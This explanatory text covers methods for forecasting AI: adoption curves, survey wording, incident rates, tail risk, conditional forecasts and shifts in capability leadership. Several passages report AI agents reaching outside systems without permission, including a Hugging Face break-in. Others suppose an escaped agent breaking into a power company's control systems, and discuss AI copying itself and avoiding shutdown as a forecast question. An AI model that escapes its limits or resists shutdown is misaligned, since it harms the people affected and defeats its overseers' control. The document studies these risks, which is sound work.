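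## Projecting how fast AI is adopted

The share of firms that use AI can't pass 100%, whereas companies can keep adding computing power for as long as they can pay for it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI to produce goods or services grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, to about 10%. At that rate, every US firm would be using AI by the spring of 2030. Adoption will almost certainly slow before then, so a forecaster needs a curve that flattens and has to decide where the flattening starts.

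### The logistic curve and the Bass model

The simplest such curve is the logistic:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

The left side is how fast the number of adopters, N, is growing. K is the ceiling, or the number who will ever adopt, and r is the growth rate while adopters are still few. At first the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. Yearly gains are largest when N reaches half of K, then shrink. As *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) points out, the ratio N ÷ (K − N) grows exponentially throughout, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster can extend that line like the one for computing power, but only after choosing K.

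In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), Frank Bass described why people adopt when they do:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. The first bracket is the yearly hazard rate for people who haven't adopted yet. Bass called its first part, p, innovation, because it doesn't depend on how many others have adopted. He called the second part, qF, imitation, because it rises as more people adopt. Multiplying F by the ceiling, usually written m, gives the number of adopters.

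If p is 0.02 and q is 0.4, the yearly chance of adopting is 2% at the start and 22% once half of the eventual adopters have joined. New adoptions peak after about seven years. If p is zero, the model becomes a logistic curve with growth rate q.

Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables, and it predicted the timing and size of the sales peaks well. However, these peaks were in historical data, and predicting them is easier than forecasting a peak that hasn't happened.

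### Why the ceiling is hard to estimate

When adoption is at a tenth of its ceiling, the logistic curve grows only 10% more slowly than it would with no ceiling. Ordinary survey noise can easily hide a difference that small. Early readings help to estimate the growth rate, but they reveal little about the ceiling because the slowdown it causes has hardly begun. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) notes that fitted curves are least certain in a technology's early years, when forecasts would be most useful.

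The errors also tend to be in one direction. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, found that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of adopters in the last period observed. In data on twelve innovations, each 10% rise in observed adoption raised the estimated ceiling by about 5% and lowered q by about 10%. They found the same drift in data simulated from the Bass model itself, where the model was correct by construction. In realistic conditions, the fit could underestimate the ceiling by 20% and overestimate q by 30%. A forecaster using such a fit would expect adoption to rise faster and stop sooner than it actually would.

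Van den Bulte and Lilien attribute the drift in the estimates to a lack of information in the data, and adding parameters to the model made it worse. *Forecasting* (2020) suggests favouring the fit with the highest ceiling. But a fixed upward correction would be unsafe, because *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* found that the estimates can drift in the opposite direction when the adoption curve is skewed differently.

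### Two forecasts from the same data

In September 2023, the US Census Bureau began asking firms whether they had used AI in producing goods or services in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% at first to about 10% in early October 2025.

With a ceiling of 100%, the ratio of users to remaining firms rose from 3.7 ÷ 96.3, or 0.038, to 10 ÷ 90, or 0.111, so r is about 0.52. Extending the line for another five and a quarter years brings the ratio to about 1.7 at the end of 2030, or 63% of firms. With a ceiling of 30%, the ratio rose from 3.7 ÷ 26.3 to 10 ÷ 20, so r is about 0.62 and the forecast for the end of 2030 is 28%.

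| Date | 100% ceiling | 30% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| October 2026 | 15.7% | 14.4% |
| October 2027 | 24% | 19% |
| October 2028 | 34% | 23% |
| End of 2030 | 63% | 28% |

One ceiling is more than three times the other, yet in October 2024 the curves are only 0.2 percentage points apart. No plausible survey of firms could have distinguished them by then. Small choices about dates also affect the forecasts. Treating the 10% reading as an end-of-December figure would lower the higher forecast from 63% to about 53%.

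Two or three more years of data would show which curve fits better. The yearly gains would give an earlier clue, since they would start to shrink around November 2026 if the lower ceiling is right but keep growing until about the start of 2030 if the higher one is. However, the Census Bureau stopped asking the question in this form in autumn 2025, so it won't collect those data.

The alternative is to get the ceiling from somewhere else. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) sets it equal to the total number of cars on the road. For AI, a forecaster could watch the industries furthest ahead. If use among law firms, consultancies and engineers levelled off at 40%, a national ceiling near 100% would be hard to believe. The forecaster could also ask firms without AI whether they can think of any use for it.

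### The Census Bureau's new question

In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking whether a firm used AI in "any of its business functions", which includes marketing and bookkeeping. The share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 10% to 17%, and the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new wording. A forecaster who missed the change and fitted a curve from 3.7% in September 2023 to 18% in December 2025 would predict 91% by the end of 2030.

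Allen found that the new wording raised measured adoption by 47% in professional services but by 159% in manufacturing. The right multiplier for the old figures therefore depends on which industries are growing, so multiplying them all by 1.7 wouldn't repair the series. The new series has to be used on its own, and it is short. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports a share between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, with a rise among firms with at least 20 employees. TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter.

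Firms also tell the Census Bureau whether they expect to use AI in six months. Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared these expectations with later use and found that adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and recently about as expected. The average error was within two percentage points, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. A forecast of "no change" would have done roughly as well, because the share of firms using AI rose by only 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, or about two points every six months.

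The unit of counting matters as much as the wording, because any of the following figures could appear in a headline as "AI adoption". A Census survey found that 18% of US firms used AI around the end of 2025. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the same survey gives 32% when firms are weighted by employment, so that a firm with 1,000 workers counts 1,000 times. Allen cites a figure of 41% for the share of workers using generative AI (which produces text, images or code) in their jobs. Allen also cites a survey of executives in which firms employing 78% of the workforce used AI of some kind.

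### Workers and ChatGPT users

The longest consistent record for workers comes from a quarterly survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, give the share of workers who use it for their jobs, and they track other uses in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. The figures for weekly use and hours assisted are from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

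| Measure | Late 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI for any purpose | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it for their job last week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which workers use it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saves | 1.4% | 2.2% |

Use at work rose fastest in late 2025, by 3.4 points in one quarter, and then by 2.7 and 1.8 points in the next two. If that was the steepest part of a logistic curve, the ceiling would be a little under 80% of workers. But the same series fell by 2.3 points in late 2024, so a slowdown of this size could easily be noise.

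ChatGPT's weekly user counts are a clearer example of extending exponential growth too far. Phonandroid's *La première faiblesse de ChatGPT apparaît* gives 400 million users in February 2025 and 800 million that October, a doubling in eight months. At that pace, ChatGPT would have reached a billion in late December. OpenAI aimed to reach that number by the end of 2025, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI missed sales, user targets, fueling spending concerns* (2026). Instead, growth slowed from about 50 million users a month to about 20 million. ChatGPT was close to a billion in late July 2026, seven months after the target date, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026).

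A logistic curve fitted to ChatGPT's user numbers for February 2025, October 2025 and July 2026 has a ceiling of about 1.04 billion users. That is just above the latest figure, which looks like the bias that Van den Bulte and Lilien described. ChatGPT was still gaining 20 million users a month, and at that rate it would have passed the ceiling by the end of September.

One product's ceiling also depends on its rivals. PYMNTS attributes the slowdown partly to a backlash against GPT-5 and partly to competition, including from Google's Gemini, which had 950 million monthly users. Someone who leaves ChatGPT for Gemini is still using AI, so OpenAI's missed target is weak evidence about AI adoption in general.

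Even the date when OpenAI reached a billion users depends on which products are counted. ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users in May. The billion that OpenAI announced on July 31 covered all its products, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

### Trial, regular use and economic effect

One person can try a chatbot in a few minutes. People will use it every week only if it does some task better than their old method, and the firm's output may not rise until managers reorganise the work around it. Each step takes longer than the one before, and some people stop at each. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports a survey in which 88% of small businesses had tried AI, 74% used it at least occasionally and 44% used it frequently.

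The curves for ever having tried AI and for using it regularly can also have different shapes. The number of people who have ever tried AI can't fall, and the logistic and Bass models both assume that nobody quits. Regular use can fall if people lose interest, so a forecaster should either account for people quitting separately or avoid using these models for regular use.

For economic effects, it helps to multiply the parts:

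hours saved = share of workers using AI × share of their hours in which they use it × time saved per hour of use

In the second quarter of 2026, 39% of workers used generative AI in a given week. If these users worked average hours, they used it for about 16% of their time and saved about a third of an hour for each hour of use. Multiplying these three figures gives the 2.2% in the table. Each figure has its own upper limit. If weekly use levelled off at 60% of workers but those workers used AI for twice as much of their time, the hours saved would about triple, while the number of users would grow by only about half.

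Hours saved are self-reported, and they don't necessarily become extra output. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine in ten executives saw no effect of AI on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. In another survey, chief financial officers reported an average productivity gain of 1.8% for 2025 (Richmond Fed, *AI Survey Appendix*). The two findings are compatible if a few firms gained a lot, since an 18% gain at one firm in ten and none at the rest would average 1.8%.

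AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could increase all these effects. Counting the firms that rely on agents for everyday work would measure how deeply firms have adopted AI better than counting the firms that use AI, provided the survey defined "agent" and did not change the definition.

### Is AI spreading slowly or quickly?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI diffuses slowly because organisations change slowly. A company can buy subscriptions in an afternoon, but it may need years to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and decide who is responsible for the software's mistakes. On this view, better models don't speed up adoption much, because companies still have to make these changes.

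Measures of how deeply AI is used support them. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but that fewer than 3% of job tasks have at least half of workers using AI for them. In The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), only 15% of the businesses surveyed had fully integrated AI into their core operations. Those businesses had all been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, so typical small firms have probably integrated it less.

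Most of the evidence for fast diffusion is about how many people use AI. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that generative AI had spread at work as fast as the personal computer, and faster than either the PC or the internet when they included use at home. They counted from each technology's first mass-market product, which is a fair starting point, but the comparison favours AI because people could try ChatGPT free on a device they already owned, while a PC was expensive.

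Some early evidence for slow diffusion was also misleading. The St. Louis Fed notes that several papers relied on the Census Bureau's old question, which missed most uses of AI. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* argued that adoption was stalling, noting that daily use at work had barely moved, from 12.1% in August 2024 to 12.6% a year later. Allen, using the same survey, reports that daily use grew by about a third between November 2024 and November 2025. The two results differ because the one-year comparisons start in different months. The share of workers using AI at all rose from 37% to 45% in the three quarters after August 2025, so the stall in overall use didn't last.

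The two sides are therefore largely describing different curves, but they still disagree about how fast depth will grow. Hours saved rose from 1.4% to 2.2% in a year and a half. They will reach 10% around the end of 2041 if they keep rising by half a percentage point a year, or in 2031 if they keep growing by a third each year. Seven quarterly readings are too few to show which projection is right, though the latest quarter's rise was almost zero. The evidence so far favors Narayanan and Kapoor on economic effects, but not on how many people use AI.

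### When adoption becomes event-like

A single decision can sometimes override the separate choices of millions of people and firms.

If the government of a country with a tenth of ChatGPT's users banned the service, its weekly user count would drop by about 100 million, or five months of growth at the 2026 pace. The number of people using AI would fall much less if those users could switch to a rival. A ban on AI in a whole profession would leave its members no rival service to switch to.

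A software company could turn AI on by default. PYMNTS already counts Gemini's place in Google's search engine as an advantage over ChatGPT. Suppose 21% of firms use AI and half of the rest have the same office software. If the software's maker turned on an AI assistant and half of those firms then reported using AI, the national figure would jump by about 20 points, even though none of them chose to adopt it. Hours of use would probably change far less, so a forecaster who tracks both can tell a new default from a real change in how people work.

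When the Census Bureau changed its survey wording, measured AI adoption immediately rose by about seven percentage points, equal to nearly two years of growth at the fastest pace recorded under the old wording. A forecasting question about adoption in 2030 should therefore name the survey, quote its exact wording, and state how the question resolves if that wording changes.

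## Turning single events into rates, distributions and conditional forecasts

A forecaster cannot determine from a series of past values whether an AI agent will break into a particular company's systems next March. It often helps to ask instead how many such break-ins will happen in a year, how much damage the worst one will do, or what will follow if one happens. These questions are easier to answer, but each leaves out part of the original question, such as which company is broken into or when.

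### How many per year?

The standard model for counting separate events is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that they happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the rate is λ a year, the chance of exactly k events in t years is

P(k) = (λt)^k × e^(−λt) ÷ k!

If events occur independently at a constant average rate λ, the chance of at least one in a period of length t is 1 − e^(−λt). The rate λ works like the hazard rate for a war over Taiwan, except that the event can happen more than once.

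OpenAI's AI agents reached outside systems without permission at least twice in the first nine months of 2026, in the Hugging Face break-in in July and again in September. Two cases in nine months is a rate of about 2.7 a year, which implies a 49% chance of at least one more within three months and 93% within a year.

Two cases are very little evidence, though. At the 95% confidence level, they are compatible with any rate from about 0.3 to 9.6 a year, so the chance of another case within a year could be from 28% to nearly 100%.

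Adding other laboratories' cases gives a larger count, but several of the 2026 cases weren't independent, because they came from tests run with the same partner, and one mistake in setting up a test can let several agents out. Suppose a forecaster's list for those nine months has six cases, four of them from tests with one partner. If all six were independent, the rate would be 8 a year, and the chance of no new case in the next three months would be 14%. If the four shared a single cause, there were really three causes, or 4 a year, and that chance would be 37%. The expected number of cases is 8 a year either way, but clustering raises the standard deviation of the yearly count from 2.8 to 4.9.

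Changes in reporting can also move the rate:

reported rate = true rate × share of cases that developers find and disclose

If laboratories start searching their old logs and the share of cases they disclose rises from a quarter to a half, the reported rate doubles even though the agents behave as before. Dating each case by when it happened, rather than when the laboratory announced it, avoids a false jump in the month of the search. But the latest months will then show too few cases, because laboratories haven't yet found all the cases from those months.

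If laboratories run ten times as many agents, they may have more incidents even if each agent has become safer. Incidents per million hours of use would be a better measure of safety than the number of incidents, but laboratories would have to publish the hours.

A rate doesn't show which laboratory will have the next incident or how bad it will be. The Hugging Face break-in and the September case each count as one incident.

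### Laplace's rule for events with little or no history

If an event has never happened, dividing the number of cases by the number of years gives a rate of zero, which is too confident. Laplace's rule avoids this. If something has happened in s out of n trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The rule follows from treating every possible success rate, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely before the first trial. In effect, the forecaster starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

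The answer depends on what counts as a trial. OpenAI had incidents in two of the first nine months of 2026, so the rule gives a 27% chance for October. Applying it again after each quiet month gives a 58% chance of at least one incident by the end of December. But the two months with incidents, July and September, are in the same quarter. If the trials are quarters, OpenAI had incidents in one of three, and the rule gives a 40% chance for the last quarter.

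The starting date matters even more for a disaster that has never happened. No AI system has yet caused an accident that killed a million people. If we count from 1956, when the field got its name, about 70 years have passed without one, and the rule gives a 1.4% chance for the next year. The chance rises to about 6% if we count from 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests, and to 17% if we count from ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

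None of these starting dates is clearly right. The computers of 1956 couldn't have caused such an accident, so most of those 70 safe years are weak evidence about modern AI. But the four years since ChatGPT's release are so few that the imaginary success and failure largely determine the answer. The rule also doesn't account for how extremely rare accidents of this size are for any technology. It is a poor starting point here, though a reasonable one when a forecaster knows almost nothing else.

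### How bad will the worst one be?

A forecaster who can't tell which incident will be the worst of the year may still be able to estimate how large it will be. Many kinds of damage have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few huge cases account for much of the total. A common model for such a tail is the power law. Among events of at least size m, the share larger than x is

(m ÷ x)^α

The tail exponent, α, controls how quickly large events become rare. If α is 2, events ten times as large are 100 times rarer. If α is 1, they are only ten times rarer. Combining this with a Poisson rate gives

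chance that the year's worst event exceeds x = 1 − e^(−λ(m/x)^α)

Suppose that 20 AI incidents a year cost at least $1 million each, and an insurer wants to know the chance that one will cost over $1 billion.

| Tail exponent | Chance of an incident costing over $1 billion within a year |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27% |
| 1.0 | 2% |
| 1.4 | 0.13% |

With only 20 past incidents, the insurer could hardly tell these exponents apart. The typical error in an estimated exponent α is about α ÷ √n, where n is the number of incidents, so an estimate of 1.0 from 20 incidents has a 95% range of roughly 0.6 to 1.4. The insurer's answer could therefore be wrong by a factor of more than ten in either direction. With 565 incidents, the insurer could place the chance between about 1.1% and 3.4%.

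Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 armed conflicts between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 casualties. No war can kill more people than are alive, so the average size of a war must be finite, but the tail of the casualty distribution was so heavy that the average at first appeared infinite. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the casualty scale so that the maximum moved to infinity, fitted the tail with methods designed for extreme values, and converted the result back. They call the resulting average the "shadow mean".

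The ordinary average of past events tends to be too low when tails are this heavy, because the largest possible events may not have happened yet. Suppose 99% of incidents cost $1 million and 1% cost $1 billion. The true average is about $11 million. But a sample of 20 incidents has an 82% chance of including no billion-dollar case, and its average would then be $1 million.

Old casualty figures are also unreliable, so in a chapter of Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb and Cirillo calculated the tail exponent for 100,000 versions of the data, drawing each war's casualties from between the low and high estimates. They concluded that the risk of war had not been falling, contrary to claims of a "long peace" since 1945, and that methods based on changes in the yearly average underestimate that risk. When a few enormous wars cause most of the deaths, several quiet decades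 are weak evidence that the world has become safer.

The same is true of a few quiet years with AI, and the data are worse. Developers release new kinds of systems every year, so even 565 past incidents might be a poor guide to next year's worst case. The best use of the formula is probably to show an insurer or a government how much the answer depends on an exponent that nobody knows. The formula also leaves out the kind of harm, which matters because a hospital and a bank would prepare for different billion-dollar incidents.

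### Splitting an event into stages

A forecaster can also break an event into steps and estimate each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

A damaging attack by an escaped AI agent might involve three steps: an agent escapes within a year (50%), it gets into a power company's control system (5%), and the company fails to stop it for a day (20%). Multiplying these illustrative figures gives 0.5%. Splitting the forecast into steps makes it easier to see which step people disagree about and which one a power company could make less likely.

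Splitting an event this way can make it seem less likely than it is. The forecaster may leave out other routes to the same result, such as an attack by criminals using an AI system. The forecaster may also forget that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. An agent skilled enough to enter the control system would be harder to stop than an average agent, so the last probability should be higher than the company's usual failure rate.

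Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that multiplying the probabilities of several stages gives a misleading average when each could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Suppose each of two stages is equally likely to have a probability of 1% or 50%. The average for the whole chain is 6.5%, but three of the four combinations give 0.5% or less. Somebody deciding how much to spend on prevention should still use the average, because the fourth combination, with a 25% risk, accounts for almost all the expected harm. For a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, Bates estimates a risk of about 1.6% and thinks the true risk is more likely than not to be under 3%.

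Sometimes an event matters mainly because of its effect on a total. A chipmaker might not be able to predict a major AI incident, but it could forecast AI companies' capital spending a year later with and without one. It could then give each case a probability, as with export controls on China.

### The search for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute used conditional forecasts to investigate a disagreement about AI. It recruited 22 participants, 11 worried about AI and 11 sceptical. The worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

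In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked participants to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks of reading and debate, the median estimate fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The paper reports that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

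The participants then looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their estimates. For each one (C), they gave the chance of a yes and their estimate of the risk of catastrophe (U) if the answer were yes. The researchers calculated the estimate for a no, using the fact that the two must average out to the original forecast:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

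They scored each question by how much of a participant's uncertainty it would be expected to remove. If H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) measures the uncertainty in a probability p, the share removed is

1 − [P(C) × H(P(U given C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U given not C))] ÷ H(P(U))

A forecaster might put the risk at 20% and the chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. If a yes would raise the risk estimate to 28% and a no would lower it to 15.7%, learning the answer would remove about 2% of the forecaster's uncertainty. A reduction of this size was typical of the worried group's best questions.

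The question expected to narrow the gap between the two sides most was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap for the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate to 1%, but that sceptic gave a yes only a 1% chance.

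Some seemingly important questions hardly mattered to either side. The worried group's median chance that the US government would, by 2030, require AI systems to be tested before deployment was 80%, against 10% for the sceptics, but the answer wouldn't have changed the median participant's forecast of catastrophe in either group. Each side would learn most from seeing people it already trusted change their minds. These were superforecasters for the sceptics and, for the worried group, researchers working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

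Small expected updates are partly unavoidable. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because that alone would imply an estimate above 0.1% today. The two groups also disagreed partly about timing. They gave similar chances of a severely bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

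The conditional forecasts weren't very stable. Participants estimated how likely they would think an existential catastrophe was if AI killed people in two separate events, with more deaths in the second. The worried group's median estimate was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour, which was lower than their estimate without the events. They may have assumed that the deaths would frighten people into acting, but individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

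Another of the institute's projects, begun in 2022, did better at finding informative questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their estimates of extinction risk, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. They asked eight superforecasters to forecast each one, then compared some of the questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions with answers by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative. The best, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding badly, removed 6.3% of the uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best existing question. With only eight raters, the exact multiple is unreliable. The sites also hadn't chosen their questions for this purpose, so the result shows that interviewing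 experts helps, but probably not that the sites' questions are bad for their intended purpose.

A single question is unlikely to resolve much uncertainty about a long-run event, so *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends a cluster of early indicators. Each should be closely related to the long-run event but only weakly related to the others. For example, three surveys of AI use in offices would mostly repeat one another, while a survey, a wage series and a count of layoffs would each add information.

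### State laws and a federal law

A forecaster can rewrite a question about AI regulation both as a rate and as a conditional forecast. By the end of 2025, at least two US states, California and New York, had passed laws specifically for developers of frontier AI. If each of the 50 states counts as one trial in 2025, Laplace's rule gives each remaining state a 5.8% chance of passing such a law in a year. With 48 states left, that implies about 2.8 new laws a year. If the forecaster also counts 2024, when no state enacted one, the figure falls to about 1.4.

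The choice of class can change the count as well. Colorado's 2024 law on AI in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, would count as a state AI law but not as a frontier AI law. The states also aren't independent. Legislators copy one another's bills, so one successful law can lead to several more, and a federal ban on such state laws could stop them all. The number of state laws is still easier to forecast than whether one particular legislature will act. The count doesn't reflect the laws' content, so a weak law counts as much as a strict one.

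For a binding federal law by the end of 2028, a forecaster can separate the futures with and without a major AI incident:

P(law) = P(incident) × P(law given incident) + P(no incident) × P(law given no incident)

If, for illustration, an incident has a 30% chance of happening, and a law has a 40% chance of passing after an incident and a 10% chance without one, the overall chance of a law is (0.3 × 40%) + (0.7 × 10%) = 19%. If the chance of a law after an incident were 70%, the overall chance would be 28%.

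The historical evidence about that chance is mixed. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on corporate accounting within a year of Enron's bankruptcy in 2001. But it did not pass a general privacy law after hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax in 2017. A forecaster who lists only famous laws and the disasters behind them will overestimate the chance, because disasters that led to no law are easier to forget.

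The forecaster also needs to define "major incident" in advance, perhaps by deaths or financial losses. Otherwise people could disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in already counts. The forecast also doesn't show that an incident would cause a law, since more powerful AI might make both more likely. Rosenberg and colleagues found the same ambiguity in their questions. A regulation might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but news that it had passed could reasonably make a forecaster more worried, because governments might act only after seeing something alarming.

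### Can anyone estimate the chance of something unprecedented?

Narayanan and Kapoor think these methods fail for human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government needs to justify a probability before using it to restrict people's freedom. The justification could come from similar past events, a reliable theory or a forecaster's record, but they find none of these for extinction caused by AI.

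An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is perfect, but they think the proposed ones for AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Asteroids are an exception among extinction risks because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, since the process is purely physical. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin global agriculture. There is no comparable way to extrapolate from small AI incidents to human extinction.

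We also can't use a forecaster's record to check their probabilities for very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that you would need about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better. Someone who exaggerates tiny risks a thousandfold could therefore have an excellent record on everyday questions.

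Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people can't avoid forecasting, because calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, only a vaguer one. Hickman worked at Metaculus and had helped write the Forecasting Research Institute's study. Changes in a probability can be useful even when its level is doubtful. Metaculus forecasters gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine before 2023 in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January 2022 and 70% on February 11, while some newspaper commentators were still saying it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on February 24. But this is a single success, and forecasters could compare it with many earlier invasions, so it doesn't answer the objection about extinction.

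Hickman's stronger argument is that conditional forecasts help people explain their disagreements. In one of her examples, someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already contributes ten in a million, ten times the original estimate. The mistake supports her case for writing the numbers down, since nobody could have found it in the words "negligible" and "more concerned", although consistent numbers can still be completely wrong.

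Karger and colleagues offer a partial substitute for a track record. In their method, reciprocal scoring, teams of top forecasters predict the median forecast of another top team, so they can be scored within days instead of decades. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the method can't supply missing evidence, and that teams may simply repeat the last published median. They are probably right about extinction, because forecasters have little else to base their predictions on.

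Karger and colleagues also argue that forecasts don't need to reach 2100 to be useful, because forecasters who can see only one to five years ahead can help if they revise their forecasts quickly enough for governments to act. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to shorter forecasts of milestones and economic effects, since forecasters can build a track record on them. Their objection is therefore a good reason not to base a costly law on either 20% or 0.12%, but a much weaker reason not to forecast next year's number of agent incidents or state laws.

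For extinction risk, they recommend policies that would help across a range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible. They expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk, and so reject them. In a comment on their essay, a reader objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader adds that a policy should also have to work if the risk turns out to be high.

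## Forecasting which company or country leads

The lead in AI changes often enough that forecasts of it can be checked against similar past cases, unlike forecasts of human extinction. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index changed 17 times after February 2024, and that the median model held first place for about seven weeks. The leading company changed less often, because eight of the 17 records up to June 2026 in Epoch AI's list of record-setting models went to a company that beat its own earlier model. The leading company changed nine times in 27 months, and twice more by mid-November.

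| New leader | Date | Model | Points above the old record | Weeks until another company led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 | 6 |
| OpenAI | April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.1 | 10 |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 | 12 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | o1-mini | 6.6 | 29 |
| Google | March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 2 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | o3 | 2.4 | 31 |
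| Google | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 | 3 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.0 | 26 |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 0.8 | About 12 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 2 | About 10 |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | |

The November record of 174 comes from *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists those two models as the top two on the index, so the lead has changed a twelfth time if GPT-6.2 Astra ranks higher.

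### Why rank is harder than level

The median new leader beat the old record by two points. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason through a problem before answering, the record has risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, two points is about seven weeks of progress, so a two-month launch delay can change who leads.

Suppose companies A and B both improve by 14 points a year, with A one point ahead on average. Each company's best score is typically two points above or below its own trend, because launches come early or late and some models turn out better than others. If these misses are independent and normally distributed, the gap between the companies typically differs from its expected value by 2 × √2, or 2.8 points, and A has only a 64% chance of being ahead. The top score, whichever company holds it, typically misses its forecast by 1.7 points,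 or about six weeks of progress. For A to have a 90% chance of leading, the expected gap would have to be 3.6 points, or about three months of progress.

A shock that affects both companies equally can make a forecast of the top score wrong without changing which company leads. A chip shortage that lowered both scores by three points would do this.

The index behaved much like this in September 2026. The trend that Epoch AI fitted to records up to June predicted 165.3 for early September, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Forecasting "no change" in the leader would have meant picking Anthropic, which was wrong. The level isn't always easy to forecast, since the trend predicted 167.9 for November and the actual score was 174, at the edge of Epoch's 90% range. That miss was equal to only about five months of progress, though, and "no change" was again wrong about the leader.

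### The chance that a lead lasts

Nine changes in 27 months is one every three months, and the two later changes kept up that pace. If changes come at a steady rate, the chance that a leader stays in front for six months without a break is

e^(−6/3) = 14%

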